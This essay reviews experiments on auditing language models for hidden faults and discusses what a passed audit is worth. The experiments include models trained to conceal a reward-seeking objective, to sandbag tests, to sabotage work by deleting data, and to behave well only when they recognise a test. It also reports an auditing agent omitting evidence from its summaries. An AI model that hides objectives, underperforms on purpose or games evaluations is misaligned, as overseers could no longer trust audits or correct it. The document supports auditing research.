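An auditor's apparent success can depend on the scoring rules. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) asked auditors to identify models that concealed their abilities. To win, the auditors had to put the probability of concealment at 90 per cent or more for every faulty model and at 50 per cent or less for every sound one, and give evidence that a referee could follow. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) allowed the auditor ten guesses about each model and counted a success if any was right. It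 included no sound models, so it did not penalise auditors for being too suspicious.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known experiment appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a version of the company's model Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even when users wanted something else. They taught it 52 invented biases of these programs, such as giving any recipe a higher score if it includes chocolate. Then they trained it to hide this objective.

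Four teams of researchers investigated the model, apparently for a few days, without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's parameters and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

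One successful method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had been trained to hide its objective only in its replies, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret, and found features that became active when the hidden objective was involved.

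The underlying success rate is very uncertain after three successes in four attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. At a true rate of 19 per cent, at least three of four teams would still succeed in about one in 40 experiments, and at 99.4 per cent, at least one would fail about as rarely. For the three teams with full access alone, the interval is still 29 to 100 per cent.

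The comparison between levels of access is even weaker evidence. If access made no difference and one team had to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, so we cannot tell from their success which of the two mattered. All four teams also examined the same model, so even a study with many more teams would have measured only how hard that one objective was to find.

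### Sound models and false alarms

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, included sound models in their test. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The three sound models had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people then had 160 working hours to identify the faulty ones.

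The auditors were right about only one of the five models. They missed one of the faulty models and accused all three sound ones, largely because the oddities looked suspicious. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and the ability to retrain the models, they got two right, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Retraining was more useful as a repair than as a test. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both faulty models, but it sometimes improved sound models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was faulty. Taylor and colleagues say they could not estimate a detection rate because they tested too few models and had only one team of auditors.

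The auditor did much better in a later experiment at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two models without this fault. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss.

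The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An organisation that reads only the summary of an automated audit could therefore miss a fault that the audit had found.

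The auditor was Bowman, who does similar work on Anthropic's real models before their release, so other auditors might have done worse. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". This probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments.

### AI agents as auditors

Human auditors cannot repeat an experiment once they know the answer, and there are too few experts to run it hundreds of times. An AI agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated the model with the hidden objective. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it stuck to an early theory. When another program combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose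 to 42 per cent.

Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would do about as well, since 1 − 0.87⁴ is 43 per cent. If many more than four agents took part, then probably either they made the same mistakes or the program combining their work failed to select the right answer. Anthropic had used this experiment while developing the agent, so the result may be too favourable. A second agent, which looked for any worrying behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted faults but left a person to review many suspicious conversations.

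AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 faults, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often it found the fault with some of these sets.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
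|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| A helper program that wrote varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| A helper program that had the model write users' messages | 53.2 |
| A helper program that wrote the beginnings of the model's answers | 51.6 |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9 |
| An adjustment to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3 |

The first three tools needed no access to the model's internals. They helped because the helper program did work that the agent neglected. When the agent had to use the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never used it. The honesty adjustment did harm because it made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

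Tools that read or changed the model's internals had mixed results. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Marks and colleagues, but the successful teams there also had training data, and Anthropic found that searching the data was one of the main reasons its agent succeeded. *Pando* (2026), which tests whether an agent can work out a simple decision rule planted in a model, also reports negative results for methods that read a model's internals.

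The type of fault mattered at least as much as the tools. With chat alone, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. It rarely noticed that some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because these models treated everyone else normally. With the tool that generated users' messages, it found this bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because the imaginary users kept saying they worked for Anthropic.

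*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) planted faults closer to those that worry regulators. The researchers trained medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. It identified racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. It did better when the models mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their written reasoning, so an auditor should expect bias to be harder to identify in a system that gives no reasons.

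None of these figures is a general detection rate for AI auditors, because the agents were weaker than the best models of late 2026 and the methods are still changing. For example, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to expose hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it, by lightly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of examples. The method worked in controlled settings, but the researchers had not yet compared it with others.

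### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A high score on planted faults is useful only if natural faults are about as easy to find. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that they are, because how often the agent found a fault depended on how researchers had planted it. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their faults from documents describing them. It was 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned their faults from example conversations and had stronger training not to confess them.

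In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models by seven methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One auditing tool, a second language model that describes the first one's internal activity, identified the quirk about 41 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers instead worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, the tool identified it about 11 per cent of the time.

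This suggests that many planted-fault experiments make auditing look too easy. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the ranking of the other training methods varied from quirk to quirk, so nobody can use these figures to correct the results of other experiments.

Researchers can also test auditing tools on faults that nobody planted. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd answers that language models gave to ordinary requests, and ran experiments to find the causes. One model misdescribed a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts because two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

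Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict which changes to a request would change the answer. Three tools that read a model's internal activity had helped auditors find planted faults, but they did not improve the agent's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues think a planted fault is easier to spot because it adds something unrelated to the conversation to the model's internal activity. The cause of a natural mistake is often already in the request, and the tools list it among many other things without indicating that it caused the mistake. This evidence is indirect, because predicting the effect of a change is a different task from finding a fault, but it agrees with the results on training methods.

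Most of these experiments also leave out faults like those in the American health-risk score and Robodebt, which an auditor could find only by questioning the system's purpose or legal basis. A regulator could test this by giving auditors the legislation and several copies of a piece of benefits software, one of them with an unlawful rule added. This would measure how well auditors examine ordinary government software, which the experiments on language models cannot do.

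### What a pass is worth

An audit's detection rate makes it possible to calculate how much a pass should reassure anyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, and an audit catches 60 of them and raises no false alarms. Of the 940 systems that pass, 40 are faulty, so a pass lowers the risk of a serious fault from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the audit catches only 30, the risk after a pass is about 7 per cent.

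Taylor and colleagues note that some language models show signs of recognising tests and behaving differently in them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic, in its June 2026 system card (safety report) for Mythos 5, looked for such awareness even where the model did not express it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test lowers the detection rate without the auditor knowing. In the example, if every faulty system did this successfully, all 1,000 would pass and the risk would still be 10 per cent, the same as without an audit.

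A system's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from a failed audit much less than from a passed one, because in a failed audit the auditor has seen the bad behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to recognise audits, and they list this as a limitation. An operator can partly compensate for test recognition by having auditors examine records of ordinary use as well as test results.

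### Estimating what two audits both missed

When nobody has planted any faults, two independent audits of the same system can still give a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Biologists use the same method to count animals such as fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one auditor finds 20 faults and another finds 15, and that 10 faults appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults. If that auditor also found half of all the faults, the 15 are half of 30. In general,

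estimated total = first auditor's faults × second auditor's faults / shared faults = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two auditors found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unseen.

The estimate is sensitive to the number of shared faults. With 8 in common instead of 10, it would be 37.5 faults, more than ten of them unseen. With 12, it would be 25, two of them unseen. The method is useless when the numbers are very small. If the one problem that New York City found in its hiring audits was among the State Comptroller's 17, the formula gives 17 × 1 / 1 = 17, which implies from a single match that no problems were left unseen.

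The method also assumes that each auditor is no more likely to find a fault the other found than one the other missed. This is usually false, because auditors have similar training and use similar tools. Suppose the system in the example has another 20 faults that affect only applications in Welsh, and neither auditor reads Welsh. Their lists and the estimate of 30 faults stay the same, but the system has 50 faults and the auditors have missed 25 of them.

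The estimate can be badly wrong even if each auditor has some chance of finding every fault. Suppose there are 20 easy faults, which each auditor has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10 per cent chance of finding. Each auditor will find about 20 faults, and about 16 will be on both lists. Together they will have found about 24 different faults, which is also roughly the estimated total, so almost none will seem to be left when about 16 remain. Two runs of the same AI agent would have this problem, since the AuditBench agent found some faults nearly every time and others hardly ever.

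Software engineers have compared such estimates with data from actual inspections. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a correction for inspectors who tend to find the same errors. But the strength of that tendency cannot be measured from two auditors' lists alone, because the calculation requires the number of faults that both auditors missed.

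An agency that can afford two audits should therefore choose auditors who work differently, such as one who tests the software and one who interviews the people it has refused. Together they will probably find more faults. The estimate may then be too high, because auditors who look in different places will find fewer of the same faults. If they found 20 and 15 faults, with only five in common, the formula would give a total of 60.
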